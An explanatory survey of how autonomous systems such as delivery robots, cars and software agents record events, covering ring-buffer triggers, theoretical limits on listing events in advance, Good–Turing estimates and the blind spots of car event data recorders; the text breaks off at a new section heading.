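# Logging anticipated and unanticipated events in deployed autonomous systems

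## What is recorded, by whom, and when it is decided

Logging means storing a running record of what a machine or program does. Autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones, and AI agents that operate software, choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. When such a system fails, there may be no driver or operator who can describe what happened, so investigators depend on whatever records exist. But engineers choose most of what to store while building the system, before anyone knows what will go wrong.

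An invented case shows the difficulty. A delivery robot on a shared path steers around a puddle as a cyclist overtakes, and its side panel brushes the bicycle's rear bag. The cyclist wobbles, rides on a few metres, falls and breaks a wrist. The robot has a contact sensor in its front bumper but none in its side panel, so its software registers no collision, and it completes its delivery on time. Three days later the cyclist complains to the operator.

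*AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, links delivery robots in the city to several injuries, including a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone.

### Events and the designers' list

An event is a change in the system or its surroundings that could matter to a later investigation. The brush and the fall are both events. If the robot had passed the bicycle with a centimetre to spare, that would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event is anticipated if it belongs to a kind that the designers listed and arranged to record, and unanticipated if its kind was not on their list, even if some record of it survives.

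A robot's recorder responds to a condition that software can test, such as a force on the front bumper above some number of newtons. Although the designers thought of collisions, they have listed only those that meet the condition, which leaves out a light touch on the side panel. American law includes such a condition in its definition of an event for the event data recorder, the device in a car that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines an event as a crash or other physical occurrence that reaches the recorder's trigger threshold, or that sets off a restraint such as an airbag. By that definition, a recorder can never miss a light contact, because a light contact does not count as an event. A wider definition that includes light contacts is more useful for asking what recorders miss.

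### How a recorder saves the past

Most autonomous systems produce too much data to keep all of it. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) puts the output of a modern autonomous vehicle at several terabytes per driving hour, depending on its sensors, and wireless links are too slow to upload this much data on the road. Cameras account for much of it. The research car in *Building A Multi-Sensor Platform For Autonomous Driving Research* (2026) gained two more stereo cameras in 2022, which brought its total data rate to about 3.1 gigabytes a second before compression, or roughly 11 terabytes an hour. Its builders had to pick drives that could write faster than the data arrived, or lose frames. A delivery robot has fewer sensors than a research car, but also a smaller battery and disk.

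So designers discard some data, and *Smart Black Box 2.0* (2021), a proposal for a car recorder, describes two ways to do this once the memory is full. The more common way is to stop recording, which loses the newest data. The other is to overwrite the oldest data, using a fixed-size memory called a ring buffer or circular buffer. Both methods discard data regardless of its value. Aircraft flight recorders also overwrite old data, typically keeping the last 17 to 25 hours, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), which outlines a similar "ethical black box" for robots.

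A ring buffer becomes useful to investigators when designers pair it with a trigger, a condition that makes the recorder save data permanently. If the delivery robot's buffer holds 30 seconds, for example, its designers might have it save the 20 seconds before a trigger and the 10 seconds after.

1. When the robot starts, each camera frame and sensor reading goes into memory with a time stamp. Nothing goes to disk yet.
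2. After 30 seconds the memory is full. Each new reading now replaces the oldest, so the memory always holds the latest 30 seconds.
3. Meanwhile the software tests every reading against the trigger conditions, such as a hard knock on the bumper or an emergency stop.
4. At 17:42:10 the bumper hits a bollard and the force crosses the threshold. The recorder marks the time and carries on for ten seconds.
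5. At 17:42:20 it copies the whole buffer to disk. The saved file runs from 17:41:50 to 17:42:20, and buffering continues as before.

Robot developers can do most of this with existing tools. *Rosbag2*, the recording tool for the widely used open-source robotics framework ROS 2, has a "snapshot mode" that keeps recent messages in memory and writes them to disk only on request, for instance after another program detects an error. An older tool for the first version of ROS works "like a dash cam" and buffers 30 seconds by default. Its developers designed it for live tests in which something unexpected happens while nobody is recording, because continuous recording would fill the disk. Users can pause the buffer so that new data do not overwrite the interesting part while they decide what to keep.

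Developers can limit the Rosbag2 buffer by time, size or both. A 1.5-gigabyte buffer holds 30 seconds of data if the robot produces 50 megabytes a second, but only 20 seconds if a crowded junction raises the rate to 75 megabytes a second. An investigator then gets a shorter history of a period when more was going on. A ring buffer also loses messages that the system sends only once. If a robot loads its map at the depot in the morning, an afternoon snapshot will show the robot's position but not the map needed to interpret it. Rosbag2 can keep such messages and put them at the start of each saved file, but a developer has to turn this option on.

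The same mechanism works in software that has no physical body. In *Flight Recorder in Go 1.25*, Amedee and Knyszek (2025) demonstrate it on a small web server written in Go. Most requests finish in microseconds, but a few take more than 100 milliseconds. The server keeps a buffer of at least 200 milliseconds of detailed execution data and saves it the first time a response takes longer than 100 milliseconds. The saved data showed that a background task blocked all requests while it waited for a reply over the network. As a rule of thumb, Amedee and Knyszek suggest a buffer about twice as long as the event under study, such as ten seconds for a five-second timeout.

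That demonstration depends on the server being able to measure its own slowness. The Go developers' design notes for the feature explain that a program can identify a failed health check when it happens, but the programmer cannot predict when that will be. With a ring buffer, designers don't have to predict when an event will happen, but they still have to describe it well enough for software to detect it, which nobody had done for a side panel and a bicycle bag.

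### What survives of an event

The collision with the bollard is the easy case. The designers had listed hard bumper impacts as a trigger for recording, so the system saved half a minute of detailed data.

Triggers of this kind can also capture events that designers did not anticipate, because they usually describe a symptom and leave the cause open. In March 2026, delivery robots from two different companies ran into glass bus shelters in Chicago within two days of each other. In the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*, Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, compares delivery robots to self-driving cars that meet situations their developers have not yet modelled. A robot whose designers never considered glass walls would presumably still save data from the seconds before it went through one, since the impact alone would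 trigger the recording.

The brush with the cyclist did not trigger a save, but it could still have left a record. Many machines keep a sparse general-purpose log all day alongside the detailed buffer. If the robot logs its position, wheel speeds and motor currents ten times a second, the contact might appear as two or three odd readings from the left wheel. Nobody would notice them among the day's 360,000 sets of readings without the time and place given in the cyclist's complaint. The detailed buffer could also have been saved by chance. If a dog runs out twelve seconds after the brush and the robot brakes hard, the emergency stop triggers a save that reaches back far enough to include the bicycle.

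If there is no dog and the general log stores only one reading a minute, the robot keeps no record of the event. The side camera may well have filmed the contact, but the buffer overwrote those frames half a minute later. The remaining records are equally consistent with the robot touching nobody and with it touching somebody without setting off a trigger. An operator can truthfully tell the cyclist that the logs show no collision, but that does not establish whether one happened.

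Engineers have tried to shrink this last group by replacing fixed rules with methods that judge which data look unusual. *Smart Black Box 2.0* gives priority to video that a general anomaly detector marks as abnormal. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) has the vehicle score its own data for novelty, uncertainty or criticality and keep only the high-scoring segments. Both would catch some events that no one had listed. But a score is still a trigger, though a less specific one, and it can miss an event that looks ordinary, such as a bicycle overtaking at dusk. The 2026 system also selects footage for training driving software, which may not be the footage an investigator wants.

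### Three sources of records

The records discussed so far all come from the robot. Someone investigating the cyclist's fall can also use two other sources, which differ mainly in who decides what to record and when.

| Source | Who controls it | When someone decides what it captures | In the cyclist's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal log | The system's maker or operator | Mostly before deployment | Wheel speeds and motor currents |
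| External recording | Somebody outside the system | At any time, usually for some other purpose | A shop's security camera facing the path |
| Out-of-band logging update | The system's maker or operator | After deployment, often after a complaint | A new rule that saves 30 seconds whenever a bicycle passes within half a metre |

An internal log is a record the system makes of its own inputs, states, decisions and actions. It can include information no bystander could see, such as whether the software had classified the cyclist as a cyclist, but the company holds it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigations of AI systems by how much access the investigator has, and finds that people without full access often depend on the provider's voluntary cooperation to obtain lasting evidence. The cyclist and a customer whose files an AI agent has deleted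 are both in that position.

An external recording comes from something outside the system, such as a street camera, another vehicle or a network operator, so it does not depend on the robot detecting anything. The Los Angeles Times' *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) covers a September 2025 collision that the man, who was on a mobility scooter, filmed on his phone. External recordings can also test a company's account. Footage from a nearby camera could help settle a dispute from Tallinn in October 2026, when a bus hit a delivery robot that had crossed on a red light. The bus company alleged that the robot had left the scene before police arrived, and Starship, its operator, replied that telemetry showed it beside the road for several minutes. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, a register entry based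 on press reports, gives both accounts.

The last row of the table, the out-of-band logging update, is a way to get better internal logs in future. It is a change to what the system records, made after deployment and outside its normal software releases. For example, if a company ships new software every six weeks and sends an urgent fix in week three, that fix is an out-of-band update. Network engineers also use "out-of-band" for a separate channel, such as a second modem that lets them reach a machine when its main connection is down. Here the term refers only to when an update is sent, whichever channel carries it. If the robot's operator sent the bicycle rule between releases over the ordinary mobile connection, that would be an out-of-band update, but a scheduled release installed through a maintenance port would not be.

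Current tools already support parts of this. Rosbag2 accepts commands while it runs, so an operator can start a recording or have it pick up new data streams without restarting the recorder. With the serverless system for vehicles, developers write a small selection function and the framework deploys it across the vehicles. In Amedee and Knyszek's example, the engineers also decided to save detailed data only after users had complained and the server's ordinary log had confirmed that some responses were slow. The bicycle rule may catch the next brush, but because it was written after the first, it can't recover any data about that one.

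### When the system gives no sign of an accident

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B), published by the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, includes objective ARC2-3: "Relevant information is preserved to support post-incident analysis." For catastrophic accidents, the objective calls for a recorder that survives the crash and for information that first responders can understand without complex analysis. A key challenge for autonomous systems, according to the Club's working group, is that it may not be apparent that the system has been in an accident. The accident may have damaged something else and left the system unscathed, or the incident may have been a near miss. The group expects that supporting the analysis of such cases will require complex trade-offs between how much information is recorded, how long it is stored and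 whether it is analysed on the machine or elsewhere.

The delivery robot shows how these conflict. Recording everything at 50 megabytes a second produces 1.8 terabytes in a ten-hour day, so keeping the three days before the complaint would take more than 5 terabytes. The thin log, at perhaps a kilobyte a second, produces 36 megabytes a day. The operator could keep a year of it on a memory stick, but a bicycle would not appear in it. Analysis on the robot can use the full camera data, but only until the data are deleted and only with the detectors already installed. Analysts at the company's office can ask new questions weeks later, but only about the data the robot sent back. The working group also thinks regular log analysis is likely to be necessary. This follows from the challenge itself, since people have to search the logs for events that the machine does not flag.

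The neighbouring objective, ARC2-2, covers information to support maintenance and future development. The group considers it relatively straightforward to satisfy, because testing before release already suggests what to store. Testing is much less of a guide to what to store for accidents that pass unnoticed. The group says its objectives rest more on theory than on practice, and it does not yet regard them as proven through use.

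That is version 3 of the guidance. The abstract of the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) has the same aim and scope. The club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* web page still presents version 3 as the group's published guidance.

### Kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of evidence on how well these arrangements work, each with limits. Theoretical arguments address whether any list of events could be complete, but not how often the gaps matter. Measurements of car recorders and controlled tests of software give capture rates for events that the testers chose. In small-scale studies, researchers stage accidents with robots so that they can check an investigation's findings against what actually happened. Real investigations and field observations cover unplanned events, but only those that came to light. Surveys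 record what investigators and developers say they need, which may differ from what would have helped them.

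## Theoretical arguments that the relevant events cannot all be listed in advance

To write a complete list of events, designers would have to know every situation the system will encounter and which parts of those situations an investigator will later care about. There are several arguments that nobody can know this. Most come from work on safe behaviour, where the problem is a machine doing the wrong thing in a situation its designers missed. They need some adjustment before they apply to logging, because a logging trigger can fire even in a situation nobody anticipated.

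### Open environments

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad et al., 2020) gives five reasons why engineers cannot predict every event and condition an autonomous system will encounter. People will invent new objects after the system goes into service, and its owners may not install updates that deal with them. Developers leave out some unlikely events to save time and money. Successful products end up in places their developers never studied. Rich environments contain more combinations of circumstances than any testing tool can analyse. Finally, attackers look for whatever the developers failed to prepare for.

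A company with more money could choose to list unlikely events, and it could study a new city before sending robots there. New inventions are a stronger reason why the list will be incomplete, because a company can't list objects that don't exist yet, however much it prepares before launch. Even with a good list, an attacker who learns which conditions trigger the recorder can try to avoid them.

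A logging system does not need to list every combination of conditions, which weakens the argument that there are too many to list. Twenty conditions that are each either present or absent, such as rain, dusk, a dirty lens or a bicycle alongside, give 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, or about a million, and thirty conditions give about a billion. A recorder that saves data after any hard knock on the bumper will do so in all of them. Combinations cause trouble for logging when an unusual mixture of conditions stops the trigger from firing, or when the saved file lacks one of the conditions that explain the event.

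### The unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles, assumes that car makers' knowledge has gaps (ISO, 2022). It covers hazards that arise because a vehicle's specification or performance falls short, for example when a working camera fails to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky.

The standard sorts scenarios into four classes by whether the developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. A draft of the standard labels the unknown hazardous scenarios "Area 3". According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, the goal is to make this class as small as possible. Developers have to judge whether the likelihood of meeting such a scenario is "sufficiently small", and the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. The work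 continues after release. One clause of the standard covers unknown hazardous scenarios, and a later one covers the operation phase and includes topics for observation.

An Area 3 scenario is similar to an unanticipated event, but something can be one without being the other. Any developer would know that bicycles overtake delivery robots, yet the brush with the cyclist was not on the recording list.

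The standard includes a list of factors that can degrade a vehicle's perception. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) points out that this list is not exhaustive and that new phenomena may emerge even if a list was sufficient at the start. In the paper's example, an expert is asked why lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, misses objects. The expert might name reflections, objects partly outside the view and objects hidden behind others, but might omit traffic density, which could also matter.

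Their method for finding such omissions starts from the experts' list:

1. Experts draw a network of the factors they believe cause missed objects, and the researchers fit its probabilities to recorded driving data.
2. A statistical test picks out scenes in new data that the fitted network makes surprisingly improbable.
3. Experts study those scenes. They either put them down to chance or propose a missing factor.
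4. The researchers add the factor and repeat the test. If fewer scenes now look surprising, the experts keep it.

The method can add items to a list only if the records contain more than the list covers. For example, testing traffic density requires recorded scenes in which the vehicles can be counted.

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) explain why better measurement alone does not close such gaps. They imagine astronomers who know of two planets. More observations make the estimated orbits more precise, until the planets move in a way that only a third planet can explain. They call ignorance of the third planet "ontological uncertainty" and hold that developers can never completely disregard this kind of uncertainty for systems in open settings. Their remedies include observing systems in the field after release.

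They also give the example of a toy camera system that recognizes only cars and pedestrians. In their illustrative figures, one object in ten is something else, and the software then reports no object with a probability of 0.7. This is a reason to keep some raw images, because a log of only the software's conclusions would leave out the obstacles it missed.

Safety standards have traditionally relied on lists. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that the standards' terminology emphasises reducing risk from specifically identified hazards and carries over assumptions from human-supervised vehicles. A human supervisor can report an event that no recorder was set up to notice. Without one, an event missing from the list is more likely to go unreported.

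### The heavy tail of rare events

Any list of events in an open environment will have gaps. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that these gaps matter even if each missing kind of event is rare. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of his position paper, he warns that a "heavy tail distribution of surprises" could defeat a development process of driving, failing and fixing. In this sense, a distribution has a heavy tail if it includes so many rare kinds of event that their combined risk is large.

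Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares this to learning about a lottery by buying a million tickets. Each ticket has about a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the American Powerball grand prize, so there is roughly a 0.3% chance that a million tickets include a winner. Someone who studied only those tickets would probably conclude that the grand prize did not exist.

The example of two hypothetical fleets shows how the shape of the event distribution affects a recording list. Each fleet encounters a relevant event once every 1,000 hours and adds each new kind of event to its list after it first occurs.

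| | Few common kinds | Many rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 10,000 hours | 100 million hours |
| Events met in 100,000 hours | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds on the list by then | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Share of future events still not on the list | Close to 0% | About 99.9% |

After 100,000 hours of work, the first fleet's list of events is practically complete, while the same amount of work has barely improved the second fleet's list.

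In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Squair (2018) infers from Koopman's argument that very rare events start to appear when a company goes into production and multiplies its vehicles. If the second fleet grows from 10 robots to 1,000, and each works 3,000 hours a year, the number of relevant events rises from about 30 a year to about 3,000. Nearly all of them will be of kinds that did not occur during the pilot.

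The kinds of event in the tail also have little in common. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, attributes the variety to the number of dimensions along which situations can differ, and concludes that patching one rare problem will not fix the others. It also raises the objection that the tail must stop somewhere, just as an insurance company's largest possible payout has an upper limit. That seems right for the size of a loss, but it does not limit the number of different kinds of event, which is what matters for a list of events to record.

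Rare events can involve only ordinary objects. Koopman describes a stop sign on a pole with a person's hand on it. If the pole stands in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A log that lists only "pedestrian, pole, stop sign" is identical in both cases.

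It remains uncertain how heavy the tail is. Koopman infers a heavy tail from the character of open roads, without measuring it, and uses a definition of edge cases that makes the claim hard to test. Under that definition, any mistake by an autonomous vehicle is an edge case unless the equipment is defective, because the vehicle must have had too little training on something. This includes failures in common situations. Koopman cites a news report from March 2026 about a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. School buses are predictable, and a designer could have put them on a recording list years ago. Some failures are therefore of kinds that are easy to list, and a list that captures them is worth having even if the tail is endless. Koopman similarly concedes that the aim in safety was only ever to catch enough edge cases for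 people to accept the remaining risk, not to catch them all.

### Estimating how much a list leaves out

Engineers can estimate the remaining gap from the events they have already seen. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next event will be of a kind not seen before:

chance of an unseen kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of all events seen)

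Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 events, its staff have sorted them into kinds, and 40 of those kinds have occurred exactly once. The estimated probability that the next event will be of a new kind is 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. If the fleet logs 500 events a day, about two a day should at first be of a new kind.

The formula can be explained by removing one event from the log and checking whether its kind still appears among the other 9,999. The kind will be missing only if it occurred once. Repeating this for each event in turn gives 40 "new" kinds in 10,000 tries, so the formula uses the kinds seen once to estimate how often unseen kinds will occur.

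The result is a total, so it does not show how many unseen kinds there are or how common each one is. A total of 0.4% could come from 40 unseen kinds that each make up one event in 10,000, or from 4,000 that each make up one in a million. The estimate also does not indicate whether the new events will be harmless.

Software testers already use it. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many generated inputs. The "kinds" here are paths through the program's code. Twelve hours into one test run, the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. *STADS* treats this as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a security flaw, because finding a flaw on an undiscovered path requires finding the path.

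The formula assumes that events are independent draws from a world that does not change. Mild violations of these assumptions make its estimates only somewhat less accurate. *Forking* (2026), a study of language models, used the formula to predict how often a piece of text would follow a short context that it had never followed in the training data. The estimates were between 86% and 94% of the measured figures. They were also too low when the training data was split in two, so a difference between training and test texts could not be the only cause. Natural text also violates the independence assumption.

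Deployment can violate the assumptions much more severely. If two robots always travel together, each odd event may appear twice in the log. Then no kind of event has a count of one, and the estimate falls to zero, although the log contains no more information about the world than a single robot's would. If the fleet moves from a dry city to a snowy one, its 10,000 old events give no information about events caused by ice. The estimate also uses only logged events, so a hundred light touches on side panels would leave the 0.4% unchanged if none set off a recorder.

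Researchers do not seem to have used Good–Turing itself in the safety validation of automated driving, but they have studied a closely related problem. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) examines when testers can stop looking for new types of traffic scenario. It uses the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many football stickers a person must collect to get every player at least once. The method adds a hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen frequency to the known scenario types, then simulates random draws until every type has appeared. If a company has collected more scenarios than the simulation requires and has found no new type, it can conclude with a stated confidence that no type at least that common is missing.

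For an invented highway with 15 known scenario types, 95% confidence took 2,991 samples if the missing type made up one scenario in 1,000, 29,966 if it made up one in 10,000, and 332,544 if it made up one in 100,000. Each tenfold drop in frequency therefore requires about ten times as much data. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) follows the same approach, and its guarantee likewise covers only categories above the chosen frequency. If the tail is heavy, much of the risk lies below any frequency that a company can practically check. Hauer and colleagues also assume that the samples are independent and that the driving data is diverse enough to cover the whole task.

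*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation to deployed machine learning systems. It adds a threshold so that the estimate covers situations with too few past examples as well as those with none. This may be more useful to a logging team, because one recording of a strange event is often not enough to explain it.

### Events that become relevant later

Even a designer who knew every kind of event in advance would have to decide which ones to keep, and often only a later accident shows which ones matter. Koopman gives an example from remote assistance, in which a person at a distance helps a robotaxi in difficulty. That person may need to know whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. At 30 miles an hour, the car would have passed it 30 seconds ago, so a recorder that saves only the 20 seconds before a trigger would not have kept that moment. Nothing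 had gone wrong when the car passed the sign, and the sign would not have mattered if the road had been clear.

What is relevant can also change with the software. Hauer and colleagues describe a car that moves into a gap between two others. One version of its software leaves too little distance to another car, while a second version keeps larger distances and, in the same traffic, never changes lanes. Someone investigating the first version needs the exact size of the gap, but a designer working on the second might see little reason to store it.

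This argument is weaker than the one from new inventions, because a designer can respond by making the list broad and storing every sign, gap and puddle. A designer who kept extending the list this way would end up recording everything.

### Recording everything, or a random part of it

Without compression, the research car whose sensors produce 3.1 gigabytes a second would generate about 112 terabytes in a ten-hour day. Keeping the three days before a complaint would take 335 terabytes, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would produce 112 petabytes a day. Transmitting the data would be even harder, because the car produces 24.8 gigabits a second, and a mobile link that uploads 50 megabits a second would take almost three weeks to send one hour of driving.

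Compressing the data a hundredfold would reduce a day's recording to 1.1 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk, though the stream would still be five times too large for the link. A company could then store everything from one vehicle for several days, but heavy compression blurs fine detail, which might include the few pixels between a panel and a bag. Even with unlimited storage, the recording would contain only what the installed sensors pick up. It would include no contact reading from the delivery robot's side panel, because the panel has no contact sensor.

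Recording a random 1% of the time also requires no list of events, and it takes less storage than recording continuously. It works well for common events, since one that happens 1,000 times will appear in about ten recordings, but it often misses rare ones. If a brief event happens ten times, the chance of recording it at least once is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. The event must happen 69 times for that chance to reach 50%, and 299 times for it to reach 95%. A single close encounter with a cyclist has a 1% chance of being recorded. Retroactive sampling avoids this problem by briefly holding detailed data everywhere and collecting them only after a symptom appears, but it misses events that produce no detectable symptom.

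### Broad categories

The remaining way to make the list complete is to use very general entries. "Unexpected contact" covers the bollard, the glass wall and the bicycle bag, along with objects that nobody has invented yet. In principle, a short list of such categories could cover every case, but software would have trouble applying it.

Marron and colleagues define an event as unexpected for a system if the system has no representation of that kind of event, or if it has one but cannot connect the event to it at run time. A broad category addresses only the first condition. The robot's software could include a "contact" category and still fail to connect the brush to it, because the only contact sensor is in the front bumper.

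To make the category work, the designers would need a signal that changes when something touches the side panel, a threshold that separates a touch from wind and potholes, and some prediction of normal contact to define "unexpected". The robot's motor currents might serve as the signal. If the threshold is loose enough to trigger by mistake once in every 10,000 readings, the robot records 36 needless 30-second clips over the day's 360,000 readings. At 50 megabytes a second, these clips take up 54 gigabytes, or 3% of the day's full data. Many operators could accept that. But the robot would detect the brush only if it disturbed the motors more than 99.99% of ordinary readings do, and a near miss would not disturb them at all.

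An even broader category, "anything unusual", requires the machine to recognise when it is in a situation it cannot handle. Koopman considers this problem far from solved, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly these situations.

Marron and colleagues describe a partial remedy from database research. Many systems can store an object only as a member of some class, so they misclassify or discard objects that fit no class. A system can instead store an object's properties without assigning it a class. The robot would then log "object, 40 centimetres wide, passing on the right at 15 kilometres an hour" even if it could not classify the object, and an investigator could later identify it as a bicycle. Somebody still has to choose the properties, but a few general ones can describe many objects.

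In software, the missing signal may be a person's intention. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files issues the same command, with the same valid permission, whether or not the customer wanted the files gone. To detect an "unwanted deletion", the system would need information about what the customer wanted, and an agent with that information might not have deleted the files. The system's designers can instead log every deletion and rely on the customer to notice which ones were unwanted.

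## What crash-triggered recorders capture and miss

The event data recorder (EDR) in cars is the most widespread recorder built on a fixed list of events. More than 99% of American vehicles have one, according to a comment from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. The comment is summarised in *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the latest amendment to the EDR rule from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The conditions for saving data are public, and researchers can measure crashes with separate instruments, so they can check how well the list fits what happens on the road.

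### From impact to saved file

Under the American rule, an EDR must save data when the car's change in speed (delta-v) reaches 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when a restraint that cannot be reset, such as an airbag, deploys. The speed threshold applies separately to forward and sideways motion, so a diagonal impact that changes the car's speed by 6 km/h in each direction need not be saved, even though its total delta-v is about 8.5 km/h.

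Weyde (2025), in *Need for a biofidelic dummy to determine triggers for Event Data Recording*, follows the process through a crash test in which an Opel Corsa runs into a stationary Volkswagen at 15 km/h:

1. After 20 milliseconds the Corsa has lost 0.4 km/h. The recorder's crash algorithm starts only after a loss of 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds, so it is still waiting.
2. At 33 milliseconds the loss over the previous 20 milliseconds reaches 0.8 km/h. The algorithm starts and sets its "time zero" at 13 milliseconds after first contact.
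3. At 80 milliseconds the car has lost 8 km/h in all, but only 7.2 km/h since time zero, so the recorder still does not save anything.
4. By 163 milliseconds the loss is 14.5 km/h, well over the threshold, and the recorder saves the event.

Under the original American specification, the recorder stores speed, accelerator position and whether the brake was on twice a second for the five seconds before time zero. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres between readings. For the first quarter of a second after time zero, the recorder stores delta-v a hundred times a second. It also stores seat belt use, the state of the airbag warning light and the timing of any airbags.

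Event data recorders (EDRs) are fairly accurate for the crash itself. *Investigating Accidents Involving Highly Automated Vehicles* (Kreutner, Lauterwasser and Gwehenberger, 2019), a paper from the insurer Allianz's technology centre, reports good agreement between EDRs and laboratory instruments in crash tests of several makes. Records from real accidents were harder to use because the speed before the collision was sometimes ambiguous and items that matter for liability, such as the turn signal, were often missing.

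An EDR can also lose an event after detecting it. The American rule forbids overwriting the record of a crash in which an airbag deployed. For lesser events, if the memory already holds one, the manufacturer may choose whether the EDR overwrites it or ignores the new one. In a car that ignores the new one, a hard knock against a kerb last year could prevent the EDR from recording a minor collision this year.

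### Longer recordings, same trigger

A 2022 study for NHTSA found that five seconds of pre-crash data frequently missed the critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections and crashes in which a car left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extended the period to 20 seconds and raised the rate to ten readings a second, which increases the number of speed readings from about 10 to about 200. It set a compliance date of 1 September 2027.

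Manufacturers petitioned for more time, and NHTSA granted it in May 2026. A quarter of each large manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply from 1 September 2028, and all of them from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have another year. A new American car in late 2026 may therefore still save only five seconds of pre-crash data.

The dispute was mostly about hardware. The recorder holds the latest 20 seconds in memory that loses its contents without power, and a crash can cut the power, so the recorder needs enough electricity in reserve to copy the data to permanent memory. Suppliers said this could require larger capacitors, new circuit boards and new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the change needed only a little extra memory and minimal software work. The extension gives investigators a longer history only for crashes that trigger the recorder.

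Europe uses almost the same trigger. UN Regulation 160 covers EDRs in cars and vans, and its definition of an event, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, matches the American one word for word. According to DEKRA's *Event Data Recorder*, all new cars registered in the EU had to have an EDR by July 2024. Weyde says the UN regulation adds useful items such as steering angle and turning rate, but it too requires only two readings a second before the impact.

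### Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists

Hitting a pedestrian slows a car only slightly, because the car is so much heavier. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian and carries the person along at its own speed, the car loses 80 ÷ 1,580 of its speed, or about 5%. At 50 km/h, that is 2.5 km/h. Hard braking during the same 150 milliseconds could add about 4 km/h, which still leaves the total below the 8 km/h threshold. The impact alone would reach the threshold only if the car were travelling at about 158 km/h or faster.

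Crash tests support this estimate. Weyde, an accident reconstruction expert, reports that cars hitting an 80-kilogram dummy never reached a delta-v of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, and that delta-v seldom exceeds 6 km/h in real cases. In one test at 52.6 km/h, the dummy reached 45 km/h while the car slowed by about 5 km/h over a quarter of a second.

A Volkswagen Touran carrying two recorders struck and killed a pedestrian at 100 km/h. The separate accident recorder measured a delta-v of about 6 km/h within 150 milliseconds, but the car's American-type EDR saved nothing. In another case, the EDR saved data from a collision that seriously injured a pedestrian, although the delta-v was only 5 km/h. That car had a pop-up hood, which lifts to cushion the pedestrian's head, and deploying it triggered the EDR.

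How often this happens on the road is less certain. Kreutner and colleagues state that even fatal urban accidents with pedestrians and cyclists exceed the thresholds "only in very few cases", but neither they nor Weyde gives a percentage. Kreutner and colleagues also report that an airbag deploys in under 3% of the claims Allianz settles. This suggests that the recorder is designed for crashes more severe than most, but it is not a capture rate, since an EDR can save data from a crash in which no airbag deploys. About 40% of car accidents with material damage happen while parking or manoeuvring, and these also generally stay below the threshold.

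Accidents involving pedestrians or cyclists were easy to anticipate, since they made up 27.8% of Germany's fatal road accidents in 2016. The rule misses them because it was designed around restraint systems, which protect the people inside the car.

A better trigger seems possible. Weyde and BASt, Germany's federal highway research institute, propose using jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Hard braking that builds up to a deceleration of 8 m/s² over a fifth of a second produces a jerk of about 40 m/s³. In a test at 32 km/h, hitting a dummy produced more than 1,000 m/s³, although the delta-v was far below 8 km/h. To separate collisions from ordinary driving, Weyde and BASt also used 9,535 records from recorders in official vehicles and data from normal driving in Berlin.

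In tests, the jerk signal was clear above about 15 km/h. A pressure sensor behind the bumper detected an impact at 10 km/h, but few cars have such a sensor. Weyde accepts that jerk will not reveal every impact. BASt wants more tests of whether the trigger is robust, which matters because potholes and kerbs also jolt a car.

Regulators are working on new triggers. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues vehicle-regulation documents, lists a 2026 draft that would change the recording conditions in Regulation 160. It also lists an industry proposal with separate triggers for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, for rollovers and for automatic emergency braking. The working group's timetable, in GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, schedules this step for March 2027 and another for November 2028. An emergency-braking trigger would record some near misses, but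 only those in which the car detected the danger and braked.

### Data storage for automated driving

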